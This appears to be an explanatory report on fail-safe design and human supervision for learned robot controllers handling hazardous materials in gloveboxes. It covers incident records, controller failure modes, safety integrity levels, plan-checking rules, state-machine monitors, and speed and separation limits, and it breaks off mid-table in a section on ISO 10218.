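# Human supervision and fail-safe design for learned robot controllers near hazardous materials

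## Learned robots, hazardous materials and layered protection

Robots that work with hazardous materials, which are substances that harm people or the environment if they escape, mix, heat up or fall, have mostly either repeated a fixed program or moved under a person's direct remote control (teleoperation). Engineers are now trying a newer kind of robot, which runs on a learned controller, in places where people handle these materials. A learned controller is software trained on data that turns the robot's sensor readings into movements or chooses its next action.

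Nobody can yet give a learned controller a failure rate that a regulator would trust, so engineers build safeguards around it. Some are physical, such as sealed walls and locks, and others are programs that check or limit the robot's movements. A human supervisor also watches the robot and approves, corrects or stops its actions. Fail-safe design means arranging the whole system so that it ends up in a harmless state when a part fails.

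### Why people want robots in gloveboxes

A glovebox is a sealed, windowed enclosure where a person handles dangerous material through gloves fixed to the wall, or where a robot handles it. Many plutonium gloveboxes are kept at slightly lower pressure than the room, so that a small leak draws air in instead of letting powder out. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2024), which oversees safety at US nuclear weapons sites, cites a design range of 50 to 500 pascals below room pressure.

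The gloves are the weak point. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board lists eight glove breaches or failures at the Los Alamos plutonium facility in reports dated December 2022 to November 2023, with little or no spread of contamination. The Board's *Los Alamos Activity Report for the Week Ending June 13, 2025* (2025) describes a punctured glove and a small wound during waste packaging, and its *Los Alamos Activity Report for the Week Ending August 15, 2025* (2025) records a breach while workers were moving a heavy object.

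Gloves also make the work harder. They are thick and often leaded, and they take away most of the sense of touch, so unscrewing a lid becomes strenuous (Tokatli, Das and colleagues, *Robot-Assisted Glovebox Teleoperation for Nuclear Industry*, 2021). A robot cannot be injured by a puncture or by inhaling powder. The British nuclear site Sellafield has hundreds of redundant gloveboxes to clear, some of them 60 years old with sharp objects still inside. In July 2025, Sellafield Ltd announced in *RrOBO* that engineers had operated a remotely controlled arm in two active gloveboxes. In May, the company had given notice of a plan to spend about £9 million on a glovebox robot system between 2026 and 2030 (*Manufacture & Installation of Integrated Robotic System for Glovebox operations*, 2025).

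A conventional industrial robot doesn't learn from data. It repeats a programmed sequence, such as moving to one coordinate, closing the gripper and moving to another. This works very well as long as every item has the same shape and sits in the same spot. But a glovebox being dismantled holds cables, metal shavings and fragments that nobody has catalogued, and Tokatli and colleagues expect some of them to have physical characteristics that are new to any robot. Warehouses have a milder version of the problem. A partner of Physical Intelligence, a company that builds learned controllers, describes order packing as too variable for traditional automation. Both companies have a commercial interest in this argument, but it is hard to dispute.

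A robot arm in a glovebox might, for example, move an open container of toxic powder from a balance to a furnace. Two cameras view the workspace through the window, and a third is mounted on the arm's wrist. The arm has to find the container, grip it, lift it, carry it upright past other equipment, set it down inside the furnace and withdraw. A supervisor sits outside the box. If the container and the layout never changed, a fixed program would be enough, and it would be easier to trust. A learned controller is worth using when containers differ in size, someone has left a spatula in the way, or the balance has moved since last week.

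### From camera image to motor command

Roboticists wrote the rules of manipulation by hand until the 2010s. They then turned to deep learning, and later to large-scale learning from imitation and trial and error. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers this history in detail. The current approach is the vision-language-action model, a single network that takes images and an instruction and outputs movements.

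*π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, describes a recent learned controller in enough detail to trace how it produces a command. The network receives images from up to four cameras, each with up to six earlier frames taken a second apart. It also receives the positions of the robot's joints and a text prompt with the task and the current step. A vision-language network with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set by training) turns these inputs into an internal numerical summary. A smaller network, the "action expert", starts from random noise and refines it in five rounds into a chunk of 50 future movement commands. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, then starts a new chunk. A simple conventional controller turns each command into motor effort, pushing harder the further a joint is from its target.

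Most of the robots in these experiments take 50 steps a second, so 15 to 25 steps last 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. The heavier industrial arms take 20 steps a second, so the same number of steps lasts 0.75 to 1.25 seconds. During that time, the arm follows a plan based on older images. This hardly matters when a robot is folding shirts, but it is a good reason to have a faster, simpler system monitor the motors when the gripper is holding an open container of powder.

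Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to solve

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\log \pi_\theta\left(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-T:t},\, C_t\right)\right]$$

where $o$ stands for the recent observations, $a$ for the movements that followed them in the recorded data $D$, and $C$ for the prompt. In words: make the recorded movements as probable as possible, on average over the dataset. (The action expert uses an approximation to this.) No term in the expression stands for harm. A situation that appears rarely in the data has little weight in the average, however dangerous it is.

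In imitation learning, people supply the recorded movements, usually by teleoperation. In reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, the robot attempts the task, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the better-scoring movements more likely. Physical Intelligence announced a model trained with reinforcement learning in November 2025 and a faster method for precise tasks in March 2026. π0.7 draws on both sources and on failed attempts. People grade recorded episodes from 1 to 5 and mark the mistakes, and at run time the operators always prompt for quality 5 and "mistake: false". The grading helps a good deal, since versions trained without it did worse on every task in the comparison. However, the prompt only changes how likely each movement is and cannot forbid any of them.

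Trial and error is a poor way to train a robot to handle hazardous material, because mistakes can cause spills. Developers can instead train it with a harmless substitute powder or in simulation, but the robot then handles the real powder for the first time on the job. Or they can rely on human demonstrations, as *Teaching Robots to Handle Nuclear Waste* (2025) does in work with Argonne National Laboratory that the US Department of Energy supported.

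These models are now quite capable. Ai and colleagues had π0.7 fold shirts on a robot for which they had collected no folding data, and it succeeded 80% of the time. Ten expert teleoperators, also new to folding on that robot, succeeded 80.6% of the time. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) acknowledges that the model completed only part of a less familiar task, loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, without step-by-step coaching. Most failures at folding shirts waste a few seconds. The same failure rate would be unacceptable if each failure spilled powder, and we can't tell from success rates on household tasks how many failures would cause a spill.

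### How learned controllers fail

The best-measured weakness of learned controllers is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a controller was trained on and those it operates in. Changes in camera position show it most clearly. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) reports that π0, an earlier model in the same family, succeeded about 65.3% of the time on a simulated test from its training viewpoint, but 6.3% of the time after the camera turned by 15 degrees. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests a model on LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark that disturbs tasks in seven ways. Changes in lighting, background and sensor noise each lowered the model's success rate by less than 2 percentage points, while a change of camera pose lowered it by 78.8 points, to 9.8%.

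Newer designs do much better. NEO-VLA, which feeds pixels straight into the main network without a separate image encoder, scored 89.7% overall on LIBERO-Plus, according to DoNews' *NEO‑VLA推出原生视觉‑语言‑动作机器人策略* (2026). So moving a camera does not inevitably make a learned controller's performance collapse, although NEO-VLA still failed roughly one time in ten.

Results on real robots are similarly mixed. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a robot with cameras in new positions succeeded in 5 of 30 attempts at a headphone-stand task that needs fine alignment. A better training method raised this to 14 of 30. With the same method, the robot succeeded in all 30 attempts at a laptop-lid task, where the object is large and contact guides the movement. The remaining failures came from thin objects, poor visibility and misjudged depth. Gripping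 a small container on a balance seems closer to the headphone task than to the laptop task.

Camera shift is a practical worry in gloveboxes. The UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA) reports that a team building a mock-up of Sellafield's robot system found that the external camera had no fixed position relative to the arm. Safety benchmarks may not capture this. *MANIGUARD* (2026) runs each model 3,000 times through simulated safety scenarios, but deliberately keeps the cameras where they were during fine-tuning, the last stage of training. This is a reasonable way to compare models, but it provides very little evidence about how a model would perform after a camera is knocked out of position.

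Small errors can also accumulate. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, warn that a robot may look competent at every step while risk builds unnoticed, until a later contact with an object reveals it. In the glovebox, for example, a robot might grip a container slightly off centre, weigh and carry it without visible trouble, and then catch it on the lip of the furnace.

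A rough calculation shows how much small errors can compound. Suppose a controller makes $T$ decisions and slips with probability $\varepsilon$ at each one. If it recovers at once from every slip, the expected number of bad decisions is $\varepsilon T$. But a slip can carry the arm into positions that no demonstrator visited, where every later decision may also be bad. If they all are, the expected number rises to about $\varepsilon T^2/2$. With a decision every half second, a one-minute carry takes 120 decisions. At one slip per thousand decisions, the first formula gives 0.12 bad decisions and the second gives about seven. Real controllers fall between the two, and training on recoveries moves them toward the lower figure.

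A learned controller can also produce wrong commands that look confident. The action expert turns noise into 50 commands whatever the cameras show. Even when the image is unlike anything in training, the commands are smooth and definite, and they may not indicate that they are unreliable. Developers therefore add separate detectors. *VLA-Scope* (2026) leaves an existing model unchanged and trains classifiers to recognise unfamiliar inputs, including seven predefined types of disturbance, while another program predicts whether the attempt will fail. Separating the two tasks makes sense because a robot can succeed under strange lighting and fail in a familiar scene.

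All of this assumes that the sensors work. Leaded glovebox windows turn yellow and brittle under radiation, and Tokatli and colleagues report that some develop a web of fine cracks. Dust settles on everything, and glare hides edges. Depth cameras may miss a clear beaker and measure the distance to whatever is behind it. Radiation also damages electronics because charge builds up inside components, which shifts the voltages at which transistors switch and eventually makes the components fail. Ordinary parts may last from tens to thousands of hours, and Tokatli and colleagues see no easy way to predict when one will fail. Radiation-hardened cameras exist, but in 2021 the toughest were at the prototype or early commercial stage.

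### What the material adds

Any robot can knock something over, but hazardous material changes the consequences. Records of glovebox accidents include good examples, all of them involving people.

A slight bump can puncture a glovebox glove. In early 2026, scaffolding parts being moved in and out of storage at Los Alamos struck the gloves of a nearby glovebox and made a small hole. The worker who later used the glove missed the minimal contamination on the first scan, but a check at the exit detected it, according to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Los Alamos Activity Report for the Week Ending March 13, 2026* (2026). Inspectors would have struggled to see the hole because of its location, and a robot's elbow could make a similar one from inside the glovebox.

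Harm from hazardous materials can go unnoticed at first and continue after the event. *Investigation of a Plutonium 238 Skin Puncture Event* (Costigan, Hoover and Nappi, 2020) describes a worker who was replacing a thin cable with frayed ends inside a glovebox. Monitoring staff found contamination on one finger and washed it off. They saw no wound and agreed the same day that there had been no puncture. Twelve days later, a urine test showed a significant intake of plutonium. A surgeon then had to use a radiation detector to find the skin to cut out. The official estimate of committed dose, which includes the radiation that absorbed material will deliver over the following years, was 36 millisieverts overall and 1.19 sieverts to the surface of the bones. Drugs that bind plutonium might have lowered the dose if treatment had started sooner.

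The harm also reaches bystanders. In June 2020, air monitors sounded at Los Alamos as a worker pulled out of the glovebox gloves after weighing and packaging plutonium oxide powder, according to an Associated Press story in NukeWatch's *15 LANL Workers Tested for Radiation Exposure After Mishap*. Fifteen people were in the room, and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board later reported that tests found plutonium inside that worker and six others.

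The last difference is that a robot near hazardous materials is harder to rescue when it fails. Someone can switch off a jammed warehouse robot and walk over to it, but when an arm jams in a glovebox with an open container in its gripper, the obvious remedy is to put hands back into the gloves, which is the exposure the robot was there to prevent. Technicians must repair an arm mounted inside the box in place, and anything they remove has to be decontaminated and fit through a small port. Where radiation is too high for anyone to enter, it may be impossible to rescue the robot.

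### Terms from safety engineering

Engineers were designing protection around unreliable equipment long before learned controllers, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

A safe state is one in which people can leave the robot and the material without the danger growing. Most machines are safe when switched off, but a robot in the glovebox may not be. If its gripper needs power to hold, cutting the power will make it drop the container, and if the arm stops at the mouth of a hot furnace, the powder will keep heating. A fail-safe gripper would have a spring that holds it closed when the power fails. A safe state for the whole task might be the container standing upright on a flat tray, well away from the furnace, with the arm still.

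Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on protective systems working correctly when needed. The main international standard, IEC 61508, grades each protective function by safety integrity level (SIL), using one of two measures. For functions needed no more than once a year, it uses the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a safeguard does not work when needed. For functions that work more often or continuously, it uses the number of dangerous failures per hour.

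| Level | Probability of failure on demand (once a year or less) | Dangerous failures per hour (more often or continuous) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

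How often the learned controller makes dangerous errors affects which scale applies. If it makes one a year and a safeguard misses one demand in 100, an error gets through about once a century. If it makes one a week, the same safeguard lets an error through roughly every two years, and the standard no longer allows the first scale. A safeguard's grade therefore means little without an estimate of the controller's rate of dangerous errors.

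Defence in depth means placing several safeguard layers one behind another. A safeguard layer is any measure that can by itself stop an error from becoming an accident. Defence in depth works to the extent that the layers fail independently, so the main threat to it is common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several layers together. A safety case is the structured argument, with evidence, that the whole arrangement is safe enough for a stated use.

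The hierarchy of controls ranks protective measures by how little they depend on people's behaviour. Removing the hazard comes first, then replacing it with something less dangerous, then engineering measures such as barriers, then procedures and training, and then protective clothing. Moving workers' hands out of the glovebox is an engineering measure. The Los Alamos investigators found that protection from the frayed cable had rested "solely on employee awareness", which puts it near the bottom of the hierarchy. Having a supervisor watch a screen also ranks near the bottom, which is a reason not to make the supervisor the main defence.

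### The layers around the glovebox robot

In the order in which they act, the layers around the arm and its container are these:

1. Hard safety rules apply before the arm moves. These are fixed limits or prohibitions that engineers write and the learned controller cannot change, for example that no open container goes to a furnace above a set temperature. An interlock, a device that physically prevents an action unless a stated condition holds, can enforce such a rule by keeping the furnace door locked.
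2. Limits on speed, force and position apply during the movement. A safety filter, software between the learned controller and the motors, alters or blocks commands that would tilt the container too far or bring the elbow too close to the window.
3. A runtime monitor, a program that watches the robot at work, looks for signs of coming failure, such as a slipping grip or an unfamiliar image. It then sends an alert, a signal that asks a person to look or act.
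4. The supervisor decides whether to let the robot continue, correct it, take over by teleoperation or stop it.
5. Containment, the physical barrier of walls, windows, gloves and ventilation, keeps the powder in after everything else has failed. Its strength varies, as the glove record suggests.

In practice the layers overlap. In March 2025 the team with the Sellafield mock-up demonstrated a learned detector that finds scissors, knives and other sharp objects in the camera image. The control system then draws a virtual no-go zone around each one. The zone is a limit of the second kind, but it appears only if the detector has recognised the object, so it shares some of the weaknesses of the learned controller it guards against.

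Several layers of protection can also depend on the same window. In June 2023, operators at Los Alamos heated old, poorly characterised material in a glovebox furnace. It gave off an abnormal amount of smoke and the windows fogged, according to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The operators were working by hand, but if the robot arm had been carrying the next container, the fog would have hidden it from the window cameras, and so from the learned controller and any runtime monitor using the same images. A supervisor looking through the glass would not have seen it either.

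## Checking the task against safety rules before the robot moves

Some dangers lie in the task itself, and no limit on speed or tilt will prevent them. A robot arm can smoothly pour one liquid into another that reacts violently with it, or gently set a sealed vessel on a heater and leave it there until the pressure bursts it. The smoke in the Los Alamos glovebox came from the material that the operators heated, so an arm that loaded the same furnace steadily would have produced the same smoke.

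Amounts and timing can be dangerous too. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for self-driving laboratories (where software chooses experiments and robots carry them out), gives the example of a planner that orders a robot to add a catalyst all at once. The robot can add the catalyst flawlessly at either speed, but adding it all at once makes the reaction heat up faster than the equipment can cool it, while adding it slowly keeps the temperature within bounds.

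*Safe-SDL* calls the difference between a well-formed command and a safe one the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap". Software is getting good at producing well-formed commands. *From Prompts to Protocols* (Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz, 2026) describes an AI agent that turns plain-language requests into laboratory protocols, with automated validation. It succeeds on the first attempt 97% of the time in three simulated laboratories. But a laboratory's software can accept a protocol that heats a sealed vessel, unless someone has written a rule against it.

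### From instruction to permission

Software can only check a plan that is in a machine-readable form. Chemists already have such forms, including XDL, a language that made published procedures executable by machines (*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, 2026). A learned controller's movement commands can't be checked against chemical safety rules, because a list of joint positions contains nothing about chemistry. The check has to happen one level up, where the system chooses a step such as "place the container in the furnace".

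For the glovebox, it might go like this:

1. The supervisor gives an instruction: heat sample 14.
2. A planner, perhaps a language model, proposes steps. The arm takes the container from the balance and sets it on a stand in front of the furnace. The door opens, the arm moves the container inside, the door closes and the furnace heats up.
3. A checking program reads the container's barcode and looks up the material, including the highest temperature that anyone has approved for it. It also reads the state of the equipment, such as the furnace temperature and whether another container is already inside.
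4. The program tests each step against the written rules, using the conditions that the earlier steps would leave behind.
5. It permits the plan, refuses it or refers it to a person.

Many of the rules in step 4 are simple comparisons. *Safe-SDL* writes each one as a function $c_i(x)$ of the laboratory's state $x$, and allows only states in which every $c_i(x) \le 0$. One function for the furnace is $c(x) = T_{\text{furnace}} - T_{\text{max}}$, where $T_{\text{max}}$ is the approved limit for that material. If the furnace is 20 degrees above the limit, $c(x) = 20$ and the plan fails the check.

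The framework's program first locks the equipment so that nothing else can change it between this test and the action. It then simulates the whole path to the target, because a temperature can overshoot on its way to an acceptable final value. After the robot acts, the program checks that the real state matches the planned one.

This design is sensible, but there is little direct evidence that it works. *Safe-SDL* relies on analysis of other groups' systems, and it presents the catalyst example as a timeline diagram, without measurements from a run. It leaves deployment results to future versions. It also suggests giving a laboratory more autonomy after a number of successful operations, typically hundreds. By a common statistical rule of thumb, after 300 operations without an incident we can be 95% confident only that the incident rate is below about 1 in 100, which is weak assurance for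 work with toxic powder.

A fixed scale can determine whether a plan is refused or referred to a person. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) uses four levels: the robot proceeds with harmless tasks, verifies or corrects itself on low-risk ones, stops and alerts someone at moderate risk, and refuses at high risk. A plan involving a material with no database entry should probably be referred to a person, however the planner classifies the material.

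### A rule about order

Some rules depend on what has already happened, so a comparison at a single moment can't express them. Temporal logic is a notation for such rules. Suppose the stand in front of the furnace has a switch that closes when a container sits flat on it. To keep the arm from approaching a hot, open furnace with a badly gripped container, engineers require that the furnace stays shut until the container is seated on the stand:

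$$\text{shut} \;\, \mathbf{W} \;\, \text{seated}$$

The $\mathbf{W}$ stands for "weak until". "Shut" has to be true at every step until "seated" first becomes true. "Weak" means the container never has to arrive. Under the strong version, a robot that did nothing would break the rule.

A program can turn this formula into a small state machine. It starts in the state "waiting" and updates at every step:

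| Current state | Container seated | Not seated, door shut | Not seated, door open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Released | Waiting | **Violated** |
| Released | Released | Released | Released |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

Say the planner swaps two steps and opens the door before the arm has put the container down. The state machine stays in "waiting" while the arm lifts the container, then moves to "violated" when the door opens. It can't leave that state, so later correct steps can't hide the error, and the program can report which step broke which rule. Before the robot moves, the program feeds the machine the plan's predicted states. During the work, it can feed the same machine sensor readings.

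Another flaw is that the rule covers only the first container. Once the machine reaches "released", it stays there, so the door may open at any time when the arm fetches a second container. The engineers need to reset the machine for each new container. This is easy to forget, and the software would give no warning, since it would be applying the formula correctly.

### Tasks completed unsafely

*MANIGUARD* uses this method to grade learned controllers on 200 simulated household tasks. One group of tasks has a rule of the same form as the furnace rule: the jar must stay on the table until it is closed. The state machines read positions and contacts from the simulator's own record, so no learned classifier influences the verdict. They only observe, so a robot that breaks a rule carries on and can still complete the task.

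Among controllers fine-tuned for these tasks, between 6% and 21% of successful runs broke a safety rule. Success rates are also a poor guide to which controller is safer. π0 and its successor π0.5 completed 32.0% and 31.8% of tasks, but broke rules in 23.8% and 17.5% of runs.

A low violation rate can also be misleading. Controllers without fine-tuning obeyed the rules in 78% to 83% of runs but completed at most 1.8% of the tasks. The robot never touched a relevant object in half to four-fifths of the runs without a violation. In runs where it did touch one, it broke a rule 30% to 54% of the time.

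Fine-tuning on demonstrations that obeyed the rules lowered π0.5's violation rate from 54% to 21% in runs where the robot touched something relevant. Putting the rule into the controller's instructions had mixed effects. With the jar, a plain-language rule raised the share of these runs without a violation by 11 to 13 percentage points for all three controllers. In tasks with stacked objects, it lowered the share by 7 to 8 points for two of the three, so a rule in a prompt does not reliably prevent violations.

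These percentages don't transfer to real robots. *MANIGUARD* compared simulation with a physical arm in 12 matched settings, with 30 runs of each. Task success rates in simulation and on the arm were strongly correlated (0.91), but violation rates were almost uncorrelated (0.09). Part of the mismatch may come from the scoring, since a human operator judged the physical runs. The definitions are also suited to household tasks. A liquid counts as spilled only when more than 15% of it has left the container. By that standard, a robot could spill a tenth of a toxic powder in a glovebox without committing a violation.

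### Building the checks into the task

A check made before the robot first moves can go out of date while it works. A behaviour tree can repeat the check at the right moments. It is a branching diagram of actions and conditions that a program runs through repeatedly. Each item returns success, failure or "still running". A "sequence" succeeds only if all its items succeed, and a "fallback" succeeds if any one of its items does.

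For the furnace, a sequence might contain the items "temperature within limit", "container seated", "open door", "insert container" and "close door". If the temperature check fails, the sequence stops before the door opens. A fallback can then move the container to a safe tray and call the supervisor. Engineers can read such a tree and reuse its branches, which is harder with ordinary code and impossible with the parameters of a learned controller.

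*PREVENT* (Veeramani, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes behaviour trees for a mobile robot in a chemistry laboratory. Before handling anything, the robot takes a gas sensor reading, moves its camera to a checking position and runs an image classifier with only two outputs, "hazard" and "no hazard". If the output is "hazard", a second model identifies the type, such as a spill or a badly capped vial, and the robot takes another gas reading. The robot then either carries on or sends a person a message with a picture and waits for permission.

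In tests with staged hazards, the system raised no false alarms and missed no hazards. This is encouraging, although staged hazards tend to resemble the ones the designers had in mind. When the first classifier finds no hazard, the robot proceeds without running the second model, so the second check reduces false alarms but can't catch a hazard the first one missed. The gas sensor would be little help in the glovebox, because it detects vapours and a toxic powder may give off none.

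### Can a language model judge the hazard?

Asking a language model whether a plan is safe could avoid the slow work of writing rules by hand, but the model may miss hazards. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models on 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 written laboratory scenarios. The best model on the text-only multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o, scored 86.55%. When models had to list the hazards in a scenario themselves, none reached 70%.

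On average, models found 70% of the most common hazards but only 53% of the problems caused by improper operation, which a plan check is meant to catch. The top models were also weaker on radiation and equipment use than on other subjects. In one scenario about heating flammable solvents, GPT-4o mentioned the fire risk several times but left out burns and the effects of breathing the vapour. Zhou and colleagues found that wrong priorities of this kind were the most common fault in the multiple-choice answers too.

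Giving the models extra safety documents often made their answers worse, perhaps because general information drew attention away from the details of the case. This is a good reason to have ordinary code look up a temperature limit and compare the task's temperature with it, instead of pasting a safety manual into a prompt.

Sun and colleagues tested newer models in March 2026, using pictures from a robot's cameras at a workbench, a fume hood and a sink. GPT-5.2 had the best overall safety score, 53.7 out of 100, against 87.3 for trained people. The score averages ten measures, including how closely a model's list of hazards matches an expert's, so it doesn't show what share of a model's plans were safe. The rate at which models underestimate serious risks is more useful. On tasks of moderate or high risk, even the best model, Gemini-3-Pro, rated the danger too low 22.9% of the time, compared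 with 5.5% for people.

A safeguard that failed that often when needed would not meet even SIL 1, which limits failures to one in ten. Models have improved since March, and the current ones may do considerably better. A language model can already be useful for raising objections to a plan that has passed the written rules, as long as it cannot overrule those rules. Its misses do less harm in that role.

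### Where AutoLabs still needs an expert

AutoLabs, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States, combines these parts in a system for operating a real machine. A researcher describes an experiment in plain language, and a group of language-model agents writes the steps for Big Kahuna, an automated workstation that dispenses and mixes chemicals. The agents check their own draft, ordinary code translates it into machine instructions, and a person reviews it before anything runs.

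In *AutoLabs*, Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues (2026) give the agents the machine's limits as text in a prompt. They acknowledge that this does not guarantee compliance, especially in long conversations or unusual cases. They tested 20 versions of the system ten times each on five experiments. Versions without a reasoning model treated a 1% solution as the pure substance and got the amounts badly wrong. Reasoning models largely fixed this. A more persistent problem was that the agents left out a necessary cooling step about half the time when the request didn't mention it.

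One expert engineer improved the results in most experiments by answering questions and correcting errors, but overlooked missing stirring commands, cap settings on the wrong plate and an unnecessary delay. *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that the delay was enough to disable a timed experiment. On the simpler experiments, three non-experts got worse results than the system did alone. They had been told to answer the system's questions but not to correct its mistakes, so their results are limited evidence about human review.

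According to Rock-Torcivia, the robot fully carried out two of the five experiments, so most of the evidence concerns written procedures. That evidence suggests a fairly clear division of labour between code and experts. A few lines of code can check every time that each heated plate has a stirring rate and a cap setting, which are details a person tends to skim over. An expert is needed to catch misunderstandings about what the experiment is meant to do, because nobody has written a rule for those.

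### When a plan passes and is still dangerous

Written safety rules are incomplete. *MANIGUARD* notes that "safe" in its results means only that the robot broke none of the encoded rules. Gaps are hard to close for chemical combinations because 50 materials form 1,225 pairs, even before accounting for temperature, amounts or order. With hazardous materials, it is better to list permitted pairs than forbidden ones, because a missing pair then stops the job instead of being allowed through. However, this gives the supervisor more referrals to handle.

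Even a complete set of rules fails if materials are labeled incorrectly. In one AutoLabs experiment, an agent asked a calculation tool about "ammonia" when it should have specified "28% ammonia". The tool calculated correctly, but the concentration was wrong. Similarly, a barcode reader in the glovebox would read a label accurately but misidentify the contents if someone had put the label on the wrong container.

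Measurements can also mislead. *Safe-SDL* describes a case in which an automated laboratory made an unexpected by-product with the same mass as the intended compound. The instrument couldn't distinguish the two, so the system continued with later steps as if the synthesis had worked. The remedy was to add a second, different kind of measurement. In the glovebox, the balance can easily provide one. If the container's weight doesn't match its record, the program should refer the plan to a person. This would catch many mix-ups, but not a different powder of the same weight.

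Every step also depends on perception. The furnace rule, for example, is only as reliable as the signal for "seated". If that signal comes from a camera, a mistaken detection moves the state machine to "released" and the door opens, with no violation recorded. Transparent containers are a particular concern, since Sun and colleagues found that models tend to overlook them in favour of opaque, high-contrast objects. A switch on the stand is more reliable, and requiring both signals is better still. If the camera is wrong once in 100 times and the switch once in 1,000, both are wrong together once in 100,000, provided the errors are independent. But a spatula left on the stand could cause both errors at once by pressing the switch and confusing the camera.

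Permission covers only the written plan. "Set the container on the stand" may be a safe step, but the learned controller has to turn it into a few hundred movements, any of which could tip the container or knock over the one beside it.

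## Limits on speed, force and position

The simplest way to make those movements safer is to limit what the arm can do. If the motors can't drive the arm faster than 25 centimetres a second, and the furnace door stays locked while the furnace is too hot, the arm will carry out many of the learned controller's bad commands slowly or not at all. Limits that change with the arm's surroundings let the robot do more, but they rely on more sensors and software, so more can go wrong.

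### Limits in safety-rated hardware

An industrial robot usually has an ordinary control system that moves the arm and a separate safety-rated one that stops the arm if it exceeds fixed limits. "Safety-rated" means that the manufacturer has shown, by an accepted method, how rarely the system fails dangerously. The learned controller sends its commands to the ordinary system and cannot change the limits.

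In the glovebox, a speed cap would give every other safeguard more time to act, and a force cap would stop the arm when it pushed too hard against something. A forbidden zone could cover the space just inside the window. The safety system calculates the positions of the elbow and gripper from the joint angles, so a fogged window or a displaced camera does not affect it. An interlock with its own thermometer could keep the furnace door shut above a set temperature.

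These limits are dependable but crude. A fixed zone around the balance is in the wrong place as soon as someone moves the balance. Force caps also tend to be better at protecting people than at preventing powder spills. In collision tests by Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, the arm stopped when the external torque on any joint passed 20 newton-metres. That is equivalent to a push of 40 newtons half a metre from the joint, roughly the weight of four litres of water. A much weaker push would tip over an open container without stopping the arm.

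All About Industries' *Sonair unveils world's first safety certified 3D ultrasonic sensor for robots* gives the sensor's dangerous-failure rate as below 1.5 in 10 million per hour, or less than one failure in about 760 years of continuous use. A rating like this covers faults in the device, so it does not account for an engineer entering the wrong limit, which the device would enforce just as reliably as the right one.

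### Keeping the robot away from people

Some robots that handle hazardous materials share a room with people instead of working in a sealed box. One way to protect those people is speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot slows down or stops before anyone can reach it. The required distance is

$$S = v_h\,(t_r + t_s) + v_r\,t_r + B + M$$

where $v_h$ is the person's speed, $v_r$ is the robot's speed, $t_r$ is the time the system takes to react and $t_s$ is the time the robot then takes to stop. $B$ is the distance the robot covers while braking. $M$ collects the margins for errors in locating the person and the robot, and for how far a hand can reach into the monitored area before a sensor detects it.

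Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot moves towards the person at 0.5. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, the robot stops 0.3 seconds later after braking over 0.08 metres, and the margins add up to 0.2 metres:

$$S = 1.6 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.08 + 0.2 = 0.97 \text{ metres}$$

The person's walking accounts for about two thirds of this. Slowing the robot still helps, because a slower robot stops sooner and the person has less time to walk. At half the speed and with the same braking strength, the distance falls to about 0.65 metres. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* calculates the braking distance as half the robot's speed multiplied by the stopping time, which gives 7.5 centimetres here.

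The 1.6 metres per second is a conventional walking speed, used when the person's actual speed is not measured. DGUV, the German accident insurers' association, also assumes it for three-dimensional detection zones. Bricher and Müller use 2.0 metres per second within half a metre of the robot.

Bricher and Müller also tried replacing the usual laser scanner with neural networks that find people in camera images. This sharply increased the reaction time: the fastest network needed up to 0.31 seconds to slow the robot, and the slowest needed 0.81. The delay adds between 0.49 and 1.30 metres to the required separation distance for the person's movement alone, and depth errors added roughly 15 to 40 centimetres more. The robot still finished a screw-tightening job faster with the best network, in 22.8 seconds against 27.0 with the scanner, because the rules for scanners assume very large margins.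 The trial involved one person and one task, and Bricher and Müller stress that their system is neither certified nor ready for use.

Someone with both hands in a glovebox's gloves is already much closer to the arm than 0.97 metres, so the formula mostly shows that the arm shouldn't move while a person is working inside. An interlock on the glove ports could stop the arm whenever a port is open, which is simpler than measuring the distance to a gloved hand.

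The same calculation applies to the window, with the walking speed set to zero because the window doesn't move. Before adding a margin, the arm needs 13 centimetres to react and brake at 0.5 metres per second, and about 4.5 centimetres at 0.25 metres per second.

### What the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 requires

ISO 10218 is the international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the application and the cell around it. The new edition appeared in February 2025. In September 2026, the European Union listed it as a harmonised standard, so a manufacturer who follows it can presume that the machine meets the legal safety requirements that the standard covers.

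The 2011 edition required only a few safety functions in Part 1, while the new one requires more than 20, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. The old edition also demanded nearly the same reliability from all of them. The new one gives each function its own default, usually as a performance level (PL), a scale from a to e that runs parallel to the safety integrity levels. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by a member of the standards committee, gives these examples from Part 2:

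| Safety function | Status | Result | Default level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Mandatory | All hazardous machine functions cease | PL c or SIL 1 |
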